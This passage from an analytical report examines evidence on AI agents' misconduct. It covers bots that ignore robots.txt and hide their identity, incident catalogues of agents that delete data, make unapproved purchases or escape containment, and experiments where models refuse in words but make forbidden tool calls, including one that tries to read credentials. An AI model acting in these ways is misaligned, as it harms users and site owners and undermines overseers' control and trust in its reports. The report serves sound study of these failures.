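TollBit's percentage corresponds to the whole expression, not to *p*, the rate of disobedience. With *p* fixed at about 15 per cent, that percentage would go from 3.3 to 13.26 if *d* rose from 18 to 50 per cent, which would be a large rise in *d* for six months. TollBit saw more disallow lines over the period, but it wrote that most publishers had dealt with the best-known bots before 2025. New disallow lines therefore probably explain only part of the rise in TollBit's percentage.

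The mix of bots also affects the overall share of requests that disregard robots.txt. Digiday reported that between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, training crawls fell by around 15 per cent while fetches to answer users' questions rose by around 33 per cent. If those fetches disregard robots.txt more often than training crawls do, the overall share rises even though no program has changed. TollBit also keeps adding customers, and each new site with a long list of disallow lines raises the share.

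### TollBit's customers

TollBit sells publishers a paywall that charges bots for access, so a high bypass rate helps its sales. Its chief executive, Toshit Panigrahi, told Digiday that the trends were also an opportunity, because they showed demand for web content. The counts may be correct, but this is a reason to have someone without a commercial interest check them. The 2025 report is also inconsistent about OpenAI. It lists OpenAI among the companies whose crawlers bypass publishers' rules, but its profile of the company says that it respects them. The profile probably repeats OpenAI's policy at the time.

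The sites in TollBit's network are far from typical. In mid-2025, 45.8 per cent of its European sites disallowed GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, crawled 3.4 million reachable sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany, and found that between 0.70 and 3.82 per cent of them, depending on the country, opted out of AI training. The two counts differ in date and method, but those differences are much too small to explain the gap. Most owners of ordinary websites have not asked AI bots to stay away, so a bot that never read robots.txt would seldom do anything on those sites that the owner had ruled out.

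Lawenda also compared each file with the templates of shop platforms and hosting companies to work out who had written the opt-outs. Their defaults accounted for 15 to 78 per cent of the opt-outs, again depending on the country. A shop owner on such a platform may never have seen the opt-out that a crawler ignores, so it is weak evidence of what the owner wants, though the owner may still be glad of it.

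TollBit's data are also weak evidence that disallow lines have some effect. Only 13.5 per cent of its sites in Asia and the Pacific disallowed GPTBot, compared with 52.5 per cent of its American sites, and the Asia-Pacific sites received over three times as many AI requests. TollBit suggests that the missing disallow lines are one reason. They can't be the only one, because European sites disallowed GPTBot slightly less often than American sites and still received 27 per cent fewer requests.

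### Experiments on the researchers' own sites

Someone who controls a site can test compliance directly by changing its robots.txt file and watching how bots respond. In 2025 researchers did this on their own institution's website, using anonymised logs that covered 130 self-declared bots, and many anonymous ones, over 40 days. They tightened the rules in stages, first asking bots to pause between fetches, then limiting them to one part of the site, and finally banning them from all of it. Bots complied less as the rules became stricter. Some kinds of bot, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked robots.txt.

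The drop in compliance under stricter rules may not mean that bots were deliberately ignoring them. A bot that visits once an hour complies with a rule to wait 30 seconds between requests even if it has never read the rule, but it can comply with a complete ban by accident only if it doesn't visit at all. Some of the compliance with the milder rules was therefore probably accidental. The finding that some bots seldom request robots.txt does not have this problem, so it is more informative. The study covered only one institution, whose pages may attract different bots from a newspaper's, but the researchers could see what changed when they edited the file, which is not possible with TollBit's totals.

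*Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024), an earlier experiment, found better compliance among the large AI companies. Over six months, nine AI crawlers visited the researchers' own websites without being asked. Seven obeyed robots.txt, including GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot. Bytespider read the file and ignored it, and ChatGPT-User visited once without requesting it. However, when the researchers prompted ChatGPT and Meta's assistant to visit, both read robots.txt first and stayed out if it disallowed them.

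The same researchers tested 23 crawlers supplied by third parties rather than by the assistants' makers. Only one read robots.txt and obeyed it, whereas most of the large companies' crawlers did. Of the other 22, 20 never requested the file, one usually skipped it, and one had a bug that made it request the file incorrectly.

ChatGPT-User's compliance with robots.txt in that test is hard to reconcile with TollBit's 42 per cent about a year later, unless OpenAI changed the program in between. On 9 December 2025, about ten weeks into the quarter that TollBit measured, OpenAI removed the wording that suggested compliance, according to PPC Land. If the rate was similar before and after that date, ChatGPT-User was already ignoring disallow lines while OpenAI's documentation suggested that it followed them. A quarterly total can't show whether the rate changed, but weekly figures could, and TollBit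 presumably has them.

### Cloudflare's test of Perplexity

The best-known dispute about a single company began in August 2025 with a post by Cloudflare, which provides security and delivery services for more than a fifth of the web. Customers had complained to Cloudflare that Perplexity still obtained their pages after they had disallowed and blocked its declared bots. Cloudflare set up several new domains that no search engine had indexed and disallowed all automated visitors. When it asked Perplexity about these sites, it got detailed answers about their contents.

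Cloudflare concluded that Perplexity was also using bots that did not identify themselves as Perplexity's. It estimated that these undeclared bots made 3 to 6 million requests a day, compared with 20 to 25 million from Perplexity's declared bots, and removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots. When Cloudflare ran the same test on ChatGPT, its fetcher, ChatGPT-User, read robots.txt and stopped.

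A Perplexity spokesman called the post a sales pitch and said its screenshots showed no access to content. In a longer reply, the company accused Cloudflare of confusing Perplexity's traffic with that of BrowserBase, a firm that rents out cloud browsers. Perplexity said it used BrowserBase for fewer than 45,000 requests a day. It also argued that fetching a page because a user has asked about it is not crawling.

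Cloudflare had to infer whose traffic it was seeing, so Perplexity may well be right about the daily totals, but the test does not depend on them. If the answers were as detailed as Cloudflare reported, something must have fetched the pages for Perplexity, even if it was a rented browser, because no search index held them. Perplexity has a stronger argument about how to classify the visits. Cloudflare's staff had asked about those particular sites, so the fetches in the test were made for a user. The companies and publishers dispute whether robots.txt covers such fetches.

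The charge that a company hides its fetcher's identity is separate from the dispute over whether robots.txt applies to that fetcher. A company can argue that the file doesn't apply and still identify its fetcher, so that a site owner who disagrees can block it at the server. The owner loses that choice when the fetcher doesn't identify itself.

Cloudflare, like TollBit, is not a neutral source. In *Content Independence Day, one year on*, a post on Cloudflare's blog, Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear write that the company's tools for controlling crawlers created "scarcity" and so strengthened publishers' bargaining position when selling their content. They also call Cloudflare's enforcement far more effective than voluntary standards like robots.txt. Still, an independent researcher could repeat the basic test, because new domains with a disallow line cost little to set up.

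### What a server's log leaves out

All of these studies rely at least partly on server logs. Each line of a log records the address requested, the time, the visitor's network address and whatever name the visitor chose to give. The biggest gap is agent visits that look human. TollBit warns that Perplexity's browser Comet appears in logs as ordinary Chrome, as do many browsers that developers rent to run their agents. TollBit counts these visits as human, so they are missing from both the numerator and the denominator of its fraction. They are also a growing share of agent activity, so the figures describe older, declared bots better than the agents people are starting to use.

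Many site owners don't count bots. Few respondents to a survey of online collections by New York University's Engelberg Center had been tracking bots before the traffic caused a crisis, and some of the bots took steps to hide where they came from. Companies that see more of the web also disagree about when bots overtook people online. Cloudflare dates it to June 2026 and the French security company Thales to 2023. Fortune (2026) attributed such discrepancies to the lack of a standard measure, since no provider has data on the whole web.

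A name in the log may also be false. Any scraper can call itself ChatGPT-User, and OpenAI will be blamed unless somebody checks the visitor's network address against the list OpenAI publishes. TollBit wrote in 2025 that Anthropic published no such list, so a site had no equally simple way to confirm that a visitor calling itself Claude-User was genuine. Even a genuine name can take work to trace. TollBit recorded about 45 million requests from a visitor identified only as "Google", a name absent from Google's documentation, and had to look up who owned the addresses before it could attribute the requests.

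Crawlers can also appear to breach robots.txt because they are using an out-of-date copy. If a site disallows a bot on Monday morning, a crawler still using Sunday's copy may fetch pages that afternoon. This can't explain much of TollBit's 30 per cent, because a site that edits its file once a quarter would log such false breaches on only about one day in ninety. A bot that doesn't request robots.txt during a visit may still be following it, since another program from the same company may have read the file earlier. In TollBit's tests, OpenAI's search crawler repeatedly fetched robots.txt at times when nobody was asking ChatGPT anything.

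Saved copies of the pages themselves cause the opposite error. TollBit built a page whose code changed every second and asked several assistants to read it. ChatGPT kept returning the same code for about 30 minutes, and Claude for more than 16 days. If the site's owner had disallowed Claude on the second day, it could have kept using the old page for two weeks without any requests appearing in the log.

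TollBit counts every request for a disallowed address as a breach, so some of the breaches it recorded may have been permitted. OpenAI had signed licences with almost 40 publishers by the time of the 2025 report. If a publisher has sold access but left the old disallow rule in its robots.txt file, TollBit counts every licensed request for the pages that rule covers as a breach.

### The model's choice and the operator's policy

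If the cookery site's log shows that ChatGPT-User opened the disallowed lentil soup recipe, OpenAI may have designed the fetcher not to check robots.txt when a user has asked a question, or a programming mistake may have stopped it from checking. If the visitor was a smaller company's agent, its developer may have used an outside scraping service with its default settings. TollBit (2026) catalogued such services and found that many do not obey robots.txt by default.

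In all of these cases, the language model only requested a page, and it may have been given no sign that the site had a robots.txt file.

The case would be different if the fetching tool had reported that the site disallows the page and the model had then opened it with another tool, such as a general-purpose browser. The model would have been informed of the owner's request and acted against it. That would be misbehaviour by the agent in the same sense as the cancelled gym reservation, and it would raise the question of why the model's training had not prevented it. If the user had told the agent to go ahead regardless, the user would be largely responsible.

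The site's log would look much the same whether or not the model had received the disallow rule before it fetched the page. Only the harness's record of tool calls could show which happened. The operator has that record, or the user does if the agent runs on their own computer, but the site owner doesn't. Neither TollBit's counts nor Cloudflare's test includes it, so the share of breaches that a model chose could be anywhere from almost none to sizeable. For the large companies' declared fetchers, the share is probably close to zero, because the companies decide in advance whether to check the file.

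If Google-Agent reads a page that a site owner has disallowed, the owner has reason to complain, whether a model or a manager at Google decided to ignore robots.txt. But the complaint should go to Google, which could change the policy for every user at once. Anthropic says that Claude-User obeys the file, so a genuine breach would most likely mean that the fetcher was faulty or that Anthropic had broken its promise.

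Researchers could directly measure the model's role in disregarding robots.txt by asking an agent for something on a disallowed page of the researchers' own. The agent would have a fetching tool that reports disallow lines and a browser that does not, and the researchers would count how often it switches to the browser after reading the refusal. A matched control, in which the fetching tool fails with an ordinary network error, would show whether the model treats the site owner's request differently from a technical fault. None of the studies described here separated the model's response to a request from its response to a fault.

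## What the incident counts show

TollBit can report percentages because it sees permitted requests as well as disallowed ones. Collections of agent incidents can't provide a comparable rate, because their compilers can't see how many tasks agents completed properly over the same period. Three large collections appeared in 2026, and two of them show steep rises in incidents. The collections are good evidence that agents exceed their instructions in real use, often with no attacker involved, but they can't show that a given task has become more likely to go wrong.

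### Three collections

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes ROGUE-AI, a project at Texas A&M University that collects public reports of agent incidents and rebuilds some of them as experiments. An incident qualifies if an agent built on a language model acted through a tool, the action caused harm or achieved an attacker's goal, and the first report appeared between January 2025 and October 2026. AI agents searched the web and found 253 incidents, of which 244 passed a check against their sources. The researchers then excluded cases in which the agent had not chosen the harmful action, its owner was malicious, or a replication would have required training a model, which left 199 eligible incidents.

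For *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), Wang, Zhu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University began with 3,754 entries in two public repositories, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. They searched these for the names of 98 agent products, for an "agentic" tag, and for "agent" or "bot" in the title, then read the linked sources and kept 695 incidents. They also checked 280 of the 2,775 entries their searches had passed over and found that 23 should have been included. At that rate the searches missed about 230 incidents, so 695 is an undercount even for those two repositories.

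For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, searched the social network X rather than news reports. They collected about 3.4 million posts that mentioned AI together with a word for scheming or alarm, and that contained an image or a link to a shared chatbot conversation. A language model narrowed these to 183,420, which the study calls transcripts. A more capable model scored those, and 895 passed the threshold. Merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents.

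| | ROGUE-AI catalogue | Carnegie Mellon taxonomy | Centre for Long-Term Resilience study |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Source** | Web searches, then the most detailed account available | Two incident repositories and the reports they link to | Posts on X with an image or a shared conversation |
| **Period** | January 2025 to October 2026 | 2016 to 2026 | 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 |
| **What qualifies** | An agent's action through a tool caused harm or served an attacker | A deployed AI system failed someone who used or encountered it | A post scored at least 5 out of 9 for evidence of misalignment or concealment |
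| **Result** | 253 found, 244 verified, 199 eligible | 695, including 261 "boundary violations" | 698 |
| **Trend** | 63 eligible in 2025, 136 in ten months of 2026 | None given | 65 in the first month, 319 in the last |

The near-identical totals of 695 and 698 are a coincidence. Adding the three totals together would count some incidents more than once. For example, all three collections appear to include the OpenClaw agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails.

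### The rise in ROGUE-AI's catalogue

Most of the growth in ROGUE-AI's eligible incidents came from cases without an attacker, which rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026. Cases with an attacker rose from 50 to 59. The monthly average for cases without an attacker rose sevenfold, from 1.1 to 7.7.

Some of those 77 were not ordinary misbehaviour. Of the 90 incidents in the catalogue that had no attacker, 62 caused real harm outside a test and one was a researcher's demonstration. The other 27 almost certainly come from AI companies' own evaluations, because the catalogue's only other group is attack campaigns. If all 27 date from 2026, incidents outside those evaluations rose from 13 to 50, which is between a fourfold and a fivefold increase in the monthly rate.

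Of the 72 incidents in the catalogue that caused harm in the wild, 62 had no attacker and two were prompt injection. Of the 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on products, 88 involved an adversary. Language models labelled the incidents, and a second labelling disagreed about whether there was an attacker in six of the 72. Even if the second labelling was right every time, at least 56 had none. Attackers' true share of the harm could be larger, because victims may not discover a successful attack or may keep quiet about it, but this is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. The gap suggests that researchers have concentrated on a different problem from the one behind most of the publicly known harm to users.

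Other proportions depend heavily on what a collection includes. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 agent-related events from 2022 to 2026. An agent based on generative AI acted in 336 of them, and 81 of those (24 per cent) involved actual harm, compared with 36 per cent of ROGUE-AI's eligible incidents. A collection that includes more demonstrations will have a lower share of actual harm, so the difference does not mean that the agents in one catalogue were more dangerous. Kumar and colleagues warn that their figure describes the make-up of their collection and not the risk of using an agent.

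### What a boundary violation is

Wang, Zhu and colleagues sorted their incidents into 12 types of failure. The most common is the boundary violation, in which an agent does more, or reaches further, than the user thought they had authorised for the task. This definition is almost identical to the first test for misbehaviour.

The category is much wider than agents that send emails or buy things. Of its 261 incidents, 170 occurred at low autonomy, where a person takes part at each step. In one, a student asked the image generator Playground AI to make her headshot look more professional, and it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes. She could see the result and discard it. The other 91 occurred at high autonomy, where the system makes and carries out decisions while a person delegates, approves or watches. These include the purchase of eggs for Fowler and the post about Scott Shambaugh.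 The 91 are the relevant number for everyday agents, although the taxonomy also classes systems such as Tesla's Autopilot as high autonomy.

An incident can also belong to several types. The 12 totals add up to 1,142, or about 1.6 per incident, which means many of the 261 are counted under other types too.

Boundary violations make up 37.5 per cent of low-autonomy incidents and 37.6 per cent of high-autonomy incidents. This is very weak evidence against the idea that models mostly respect a user's limits in conversation but ignore them once they can act, in which case one might expect a higher share at high autonomy. Wang, Zhu and colleagues draw no conclusions from the sizes of their categories, because these depend on what people chose to document. High-autonomy incidents also come mostly from later years, when the models were different. The two repositories don't record whether there was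 a confirmation step, so their entries can't show which safeguards were in place when an agent exceeded its task.

### What "scheming-related" covers

*Scheming in the wild* counts 698 "scheming-related" incidents, a broader category than its title suggests. The paper defines scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, which requires both concealment and a goal that differs from what the user or developer intended. Its count also includes behaviour that resembles scheming, might lead to it, or might help researchers understand it. Misalignment without concealment is enough, and a single action against the user's intentions can count as misalignment. An agent that bought the wrong thing and immediately said so could therefore be included.

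Fairly weak cases can also meet the scoring threshold, which is 5. A post scores 4 if the behaviour is unusual but an innocent explanation remains plausible. It scores 5 if a transcript or screenshot clearly shows behaviour that looks misaligned or covert and an ordinary mistake is a less likely explanation. A post can still score 5 if the evidence is incomplete, the behaviour is minor, or its credibility is in some doubt. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5. Only the attack on Shambaugh scored 8, and none scored 9.

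Raising the threshold from 5 to 6 would have cut the count to 182 incidents. This matters because the scores are judgements. On 52 test posts, two human experts reached an agreement of 0.70, where 1 is perfect, and the model that did the scoring, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.77 with their consensus. That is good for a task like this, but it still allows many one-point differences. Borderline cases also account for much of the reported rise. The last month had 319 incidents, and at least 137 of them had the minimum score of 5, because only 182 in the whole study scored higher.

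Shaffer Shane and colleagues write that poor understanding of instructions could explain many of the more harmful incidents better than scheming does. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, scores overreach and deception separately in its list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. METR found elements of both in 25 incidents. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user who looked closely, but none of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs. Separate scores suit ordinary misbehaviour better, because most of the messages and purchases that users complain about involve overreach without any attempt to hide it.

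### Deleted data outnumbers messages and payments

Of the 72 incidents in the wild in the ROGUE-AI catalogue, 32 involved lost data, the most common harm. Ten involved disclosure of data, and another ten involved breaches of containment, in which an agent leaves the environment meant to hold it. All other kinds of harm, including unwanted messages and payments, accounted for the remaining 20 incidents combined.

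The catalogue's settings give a rough idea of how many eligible incidents come from everyday errands. Of the 199, 42 fall under the three closest settings (15 under personal assistants, 17 under browser agents, and 10 under payments and trading), compared with 67 under coding agents. In 25 of the 42, the agent followed instructions planted in something it read. Some of the other 17 have nothing to do with messages or payments. A few relevant cases may be listed under other settings, since a coding agent, for example, can write an angry blog post. The catalogue has no setting for crawling.

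Neither of the other collections gives totals for messages, payments or crawling. Shaffer Shane and colleagues write that agents still work mostly with code, data and software infrastructure, and their examples reflect this. In one that is close to a payment, a coding agent asked to create a demonstration account gave it a paid subscription by writing directly to the company's live database. In another that is closer to messaging, an agent that had lost access to the chat service Discord took over another agent's account and kept posting.

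The inclusion rules partly explain these low numbers. ROGUE-AI includes only incidents that involved harm or a successful attack, and a polite email to a stranger does very little harm. The Carnegie Mellon group excluded disputes that arose only from companies' data practices or from training data, which would remove most complaints about crawlers. A fetch that ignores robots.txt is also unlikely to appear in a screenshot on X, because the user never sees it. TollBit recorded millions of such fetches, so their near absence from the incident collections is not evidence that they are rare.

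### Corrections, and a television series that no agent deleted

ROGUE-AI compared each of its 253 records with the most detailed accessible source, such as a company's own investigation, a security advisory or the victim's account. It confirmed 168 records without changes and corrected 76, usually changing a number, date or model name. Seven remained unconfirmed, and two conflicted with their sources.

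One of those two was a story that an unsupervised AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show weeks before its release. The broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. If the record had stayed in the catalogue, it would probably have counted as data loss with no attacker, the most common kind of harm there.

Only two of the 253 records were wrong about the basic events, but 30 per cent needed some correction. An error in a dollar amount doesn't affect a count of incidents, though a wrong date can move an incident from one year to the next, and a wrong model name would spoil any comparison between models. The check also shows only that a record agrees with its source. If the source is the user's own account, as with Bird's gym booking, the user could still be mistaken.

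Sources agree that the LOBSTAR transfer happened but disagree about its cause. Shaffer Shane and colleagues attribute it to a manipulative request, whereas Wang, Alam and colleagues present it as an ordinary hazard, an amount of tokens in the wrong unit. Whether it belongs among the incidents without an attacker depends on which account is right.

### Who reports an incident

An incident can enter a collection only if somebody notices it and reports it publicly where researchers look. The chance of this varies greatly with the kind of misbehaviour. A company whose database has vanished will notice within hours, and the story attracts readers. The recipient of an unwanted email may delete it without realising that an agent sent it, and the user whose account it came from may never look in the Sent folder.

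Operator's unapproved $31 purchase of eggs became public because Fowler was testing the agent for a newspaper column. Another subscriber might have complained to OpenAI or just accepted the charge, and no incident repository would have recorded it. Any other purchases that Operator made without asking have left almost no public trace.

All three groups of researchers acknowledge that their sources are selective. Wang, Zhu and colleagues expect theirs to favour severe outcomes, consumer products and journalism in English, and to miss failures that organisations caught internally. Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched X partly to avoid relying on what editors find newsworthy, and they report that the AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of the incidents they found. But people on X are more likely than most people to work in technology, and they share what is dramatic or funny.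 Employees who see an agent misbehave at work may not be free to post a screenshot.

Openness also affects how companies compare, since a company that published nothing about its failures would look safer in a ranking by incident count. ROGUE-AI lists 53 incidents involving Anthropic products, 50 involving OpenAI products and 22 involving Google products. Wang, Alam and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to the size and openness of each company's user base. The Anthropic and OpenAI totals also include incidents from the companies' own evaluations.

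### Why a rising count is not a rising rate

Suppose people give agents *N* tasks in a month, each task has a probability *p* of going wrong in some particular way, and each failure has a probability *q* of becoming public and reaching a collection. The expected number of incidents in the collection is

*C* = *N* × *p* × *q*

Whether agents are behaving worse depends on *p*, but the collections contain only *C*. ROGUE-AI's sevenfold monthly rise in incidents without an attacker could come entirely from the other two terms. If people gave agents three and a half times as many tasks and failures became twice as likely to be catalogued, *C* would rise sevenfold with no change in *p*. If the number of tasks grew tenfold and reporting stayed the same, a sevenfold rise would mean that each task had become 30 per cent less likely to go wrong.

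Both *N* and *q* have probably risen. OpenClaw, which gave many people their first agent with access to their email, appeared only in November 2025. Users also learn to recognise similar behaviour from each widely read story, and reporters have more reason to look for it.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues tried to allow for changes in reporting. The number of incidents they found rose 4.9-fold between the first and last months of their study. Posts that passed the first screening, a measure of how much people were discussing the subject, rose only 1.7-fold, and general complaints about AI rose 1.3-fold. Dividing 4.9 by 1.7 still leaves a nearly threefold rise, so more discussion doesn't easily account for the whole increase.

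But this adjustment corrects only roughly for *q*, because people may have become better at providing screenshots as well as more talkative, and it does not correct for *N*. During the same five months, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all released new models, many of them designed for agents, and the study lists wider use as one possible cause of the rise. It also says that a true estimate of how readily models scheme would require the number of interactions in which a model could have schemed but did not, which cannot be obtained from posts on X.

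### Why web traffic can't fill the gap

One published figure might supply the missing measure of growth in use. HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) found that traffic from AI agents and agentic browsers grew by 7,851 per cent in a year, to almost 80 times its earlier level. HUMAN Security sells tools that detect and manage automated visitors, so it benefits when website owners think such visitors are multiplying.

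The percentage is large partly because agentic traffic started from a very small base. A company representative told MediaPost, for *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster*, that about 2 per cent of the traffic the company observed was agentic. If that figure and the growth percentage cover the same traffic, the share a year earlier was only about 0.03 per cent. All AI-driven traffic, which includes crawlers that collect training data, grew by 187 per cent during 2025.

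It would be meaningless to divide the sevenfold rise in ROGUE-AI's incidents by this 80-fold growth and conclude that misbehaviour per unit of use had fallen by about 91 per cent. HUMAN Security's data cover 2025, whereas most of ROGUE-AI's rise came in 2026. The activities also hardly overlap. More than 95 per cent of the AI-driven traffic involved shopping, media or travel, according to *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*, while the largest group of incidents comes from coding agents, which can delete files on a user's computer without visiting a website.

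Web requests are also a poor measure of how many tasks agents perform. An agent comparing dishwashers might make forty requests and buy nothing, while another might place an unwanted order after five. If a new version of a browser agent loaded twice as many pages per task, its traffic would double even if users delegated no more tasks. Like TollBit's counts, HUMAN Security's data omit some agents that pass for people, which Osmonbekov's *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (2026) describes as routine. The data come from about 1,200 customers, who are unlikely to be typical of the web.

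The numerator is also incomplete, because the catalogue has only public incidents and a rate needs every unapproved action of a given kind, including those nobody reported. For purchases, the right figure would be the share of an agent's orders in a month that it placed without approval. For messages, it would be the share of emails that it sent without approval. The companies that run these agents could calculate both from their own logs, at least where the product records the user's approval. OpenAI must have had some such evidence when it said that Operator "occasionally" skipped its confirmations, but it did not say how often.

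## Whether refusals learned in chat carry over to actions

Collections of incidents leave out the occasions when something stopped an agent. Experiments capture those too, because researchers choose the requests and keep every reply and tool call. Several teams have used experiments to test whether safeguards built for conversation fail once a model can act. Their results support part of that explanation, but provide little evidence about ordinary misbehaviour such as buying eggs without approval or sending unsolicited thank-you notes.

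### How a model learns to refuse

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which leaves it ready to continue almost any document, including a harmful one. They then train it on sample conversations in which an assistant answers ordinary questions and declines dangerous ones. In the next stage, people read two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each reply a score. If reply A scores *d* points more than reply B, the usual formula for the probability that a person prefers A is

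1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*d*</sup>)

A reply that scores two points higher than another has an 88 per cent probability of being preferred. The developers then adjust the language model to write replies with higher scores. If people consistently prefer a refusal to a recipe for nerve gas, the model learns to refuse. In Anthropic's variant, constitutional AI, a model does much of the comparing, guided by written principles.

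Refusal tests follow the same pattern. A benchmark such as HarmBench contains a list of harmful requests, and a classifier judges whether each reply supplied what was requested. Developers also check that the model answers harmless requests, since a model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score.

Refusal training and testing can also cover actions, because a tool call is text that the model writes, and people can rate it as they rate a reply. But if the training conversations contain no tools, the model gets no practice in declining to use one, and if the tests look only at replies, developers don't learn what the model would have done with tools. A chat-confined guardrail is a safeguard that developers train or test on what a model says in conversation, not on what it does through tools. A confirmation step before a payment is not chat-confined, because its designers built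 it for actions.

### The argument from chat to incidents

The explanation is an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers make models safe mainly by training and testing what they say.
2. This does not reliably govern what the models do through tools.
3. The reported incidents are cases of that gap between words and actions.
4. So the incidents show that guardrails built for chat fail once a model can act.

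Researchers have mostly argued for the first two premises. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, write that developers took the "chatbot-era recipe" of training a model to refuse unsafe inputs and applied it to agents that move money and delete records. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly argues that refusal training acts directly on the text a chatbot writes, but not on an agent's choice of tools. In its experiments, agents sometimes made prohibited tool calls while also using the language of refusal. Fowler came close to connecting the laboratory findings to a real incident when he wrote that Operator had broken out of its safety guardrails by buying his eggs.

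That step needs its own evidence, because Operator might have bought the eggs for an unrelated reason even if refusals failed in every laboratory test.

### What developers train and what they publish

The best evidence about training comes from Anthropic. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) write in *Teaching Claude Why* that nearly all the environments the company used to train its Claude 4 models for harmlessness were chats without tool calls. They conclude that this was enough for models used mostly for chat, but not for models that act through tools. The account is credible because a company has little reason to invent such a shortcoming, but it covers only one company and an older generation of models. Anthropic has used broader methods since Claude Opus 4.5.

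*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) cites a survey of 210 safety benchmarks, the overwhelming majority of which evaluate text. Some benchmarks for agents record harmful tool calls as well as refusals.

Products are harder to assess. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025, using public sources and correspondence with developers. It found no internal safety results for 25 of them and no information about third-party testing for 23. Only four had a system card (a safety report published by the developer) that covered the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

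These figures measure disclosure. An entry of "None found" means the researchers found nothing public, so a company that tested its agent thoroughly but kept the results private would get the same entry as one that never tested it. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. A missing result also doesn't show that a developer tested the agent's words instead of its actions, since it may have tested neither.

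Another finding in the Index supports the premise better. Almost all of the 30 agents rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so the training choices of three companies affect nearly the whole market, and Anthropic has described how it used to train its models. But the Index also lists safeguards that have nothing to do with conversation. Eight agents restrict what their tools may do, seven have defences against prompt injection, and nine run in some kind of isolated environment. The first premise therefore fairly describes how at least one leading company trained its models until 2025, but it leaves out these other safeguards that protect the user of a finished product.

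### A refusal in the reply and a forbidden call

According to Cartagena and Teixeira, Priyanshu Kumar and colleagues found in 2024 that a browser agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o pursued 98 of 100 harmful tasks after people reworded the requests, although the model refused the same requests in chat.

Cartagena and Teixeira tested six newer models in February 2026. Three were American (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast) and three Chinese (GLM-4.7, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2). Each model worked as an assistant in six regulated fields, including medicine and finance, with mock tools that returned invented records. The assistant should have refused most of the requests, while the rest were legitimate and served as a control. Fixed software rules decided whether a tool call was forbidden. The study produced 17,420 usable runs, about 13,500 of them with harmful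 requests.

The researchers also varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before the user's message. One version was neutral, one told the model to verify that each action was authorised, and one urged it to use its tools proactively. Even under the cautious version, there were 219 runs in which the model made a forbidden call but refused the request in its final reply. These made up about 5 per cent of the harmful runs under that prompt, and they occurred with all six models.

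The most extreme result came from GPT-5.2 under the prompt that encouraged tool use. It refused in writing in 266 runs, but in 211 of them (79.3 per cent) it also made a forbidden call. For Claude the share was 7.2 per cent. In some runs GPT-5.2 replaced personal details with "[REDACTED]" in its reply but passed the real ones to a tool.

Some of these cases may be less contradictory than they look, because the researchers scored only the last reply, which the model wrote after all its tool calls had finished. A model could have looked up a record, recognised that the user should not see it, and then declined to share it. Of the 219 runs, 167 involved a single forbidden call, and Cartagena and Teixeira think such cases are hard to explain as exploration because the model called once and stopped. I think exploration explains them more naturally, since a model that looked first and then decided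 not to share the record would make one call and then refuse. Their stronger reply is that the lookup is itself the violation, just as a nurse who opens a celebrity's medical file breaks the rules even if she tells nobody what is in it.

The rules for forbidden calls seem reasonably accurate, as they flagged 3.8 per cent of the legitimate requests in the control runs. Most of those errors came from DeepSeek, which tended to call more tools than it needed.

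The study also contains evidence that written instructions influence actions. All six models avoided forbidden calls more often under the cautious prompt than under the neutral one. GPT-5.2 avoided them in 31 per cent of harmful runs under the neutral prompt and 73 per cent under the cautious one. Claude went from 80 to 95 per cent, though largely by not using its tools, and it made no calls in 74 per cent of its neutral runs. Cartagena and Teixeira therefore decline to credit Claude with better judgement. That seems harsh, because not calling the tool is the right response to a harmful request, and it would be a fault only if Claude were equally reluctant when the request was legitimate. In runs with at least one call, each model avoided forbidden calls only 11 to 24 per cent of the time. But in four of the six fields any call to a data tool counted as forbidden, so this figure was bound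 to be low.

Steinberger had said that the latest models would usually reject conduct like the gym cancellation. On this evidence, whether refusals carry over to actions depends heavily on the model and its system prompt, much of which an OpenClaw user writes.

Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that a model's words and tool calls come from partly separate internal processes, and that safety training has mainly shaped the words. They present this as a hypothesis because their experiment recorded only behaviour. One of Claude's runs does not fit it well. Claude's written reasoning identified the request as an attempt at manipulation and decided not to help bypass security. Claude then tried to read four sets of production credentials anyway, reasoning that it could "let the access controls handle whether the user has permission." It had considered safety when deciding whether to use the tool,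 but assumed that another safeguard would catch any mistake. One did in this run, but an agent that made the same assumption without access controls in place would have obtained the credentials.

### The same request with and without tools

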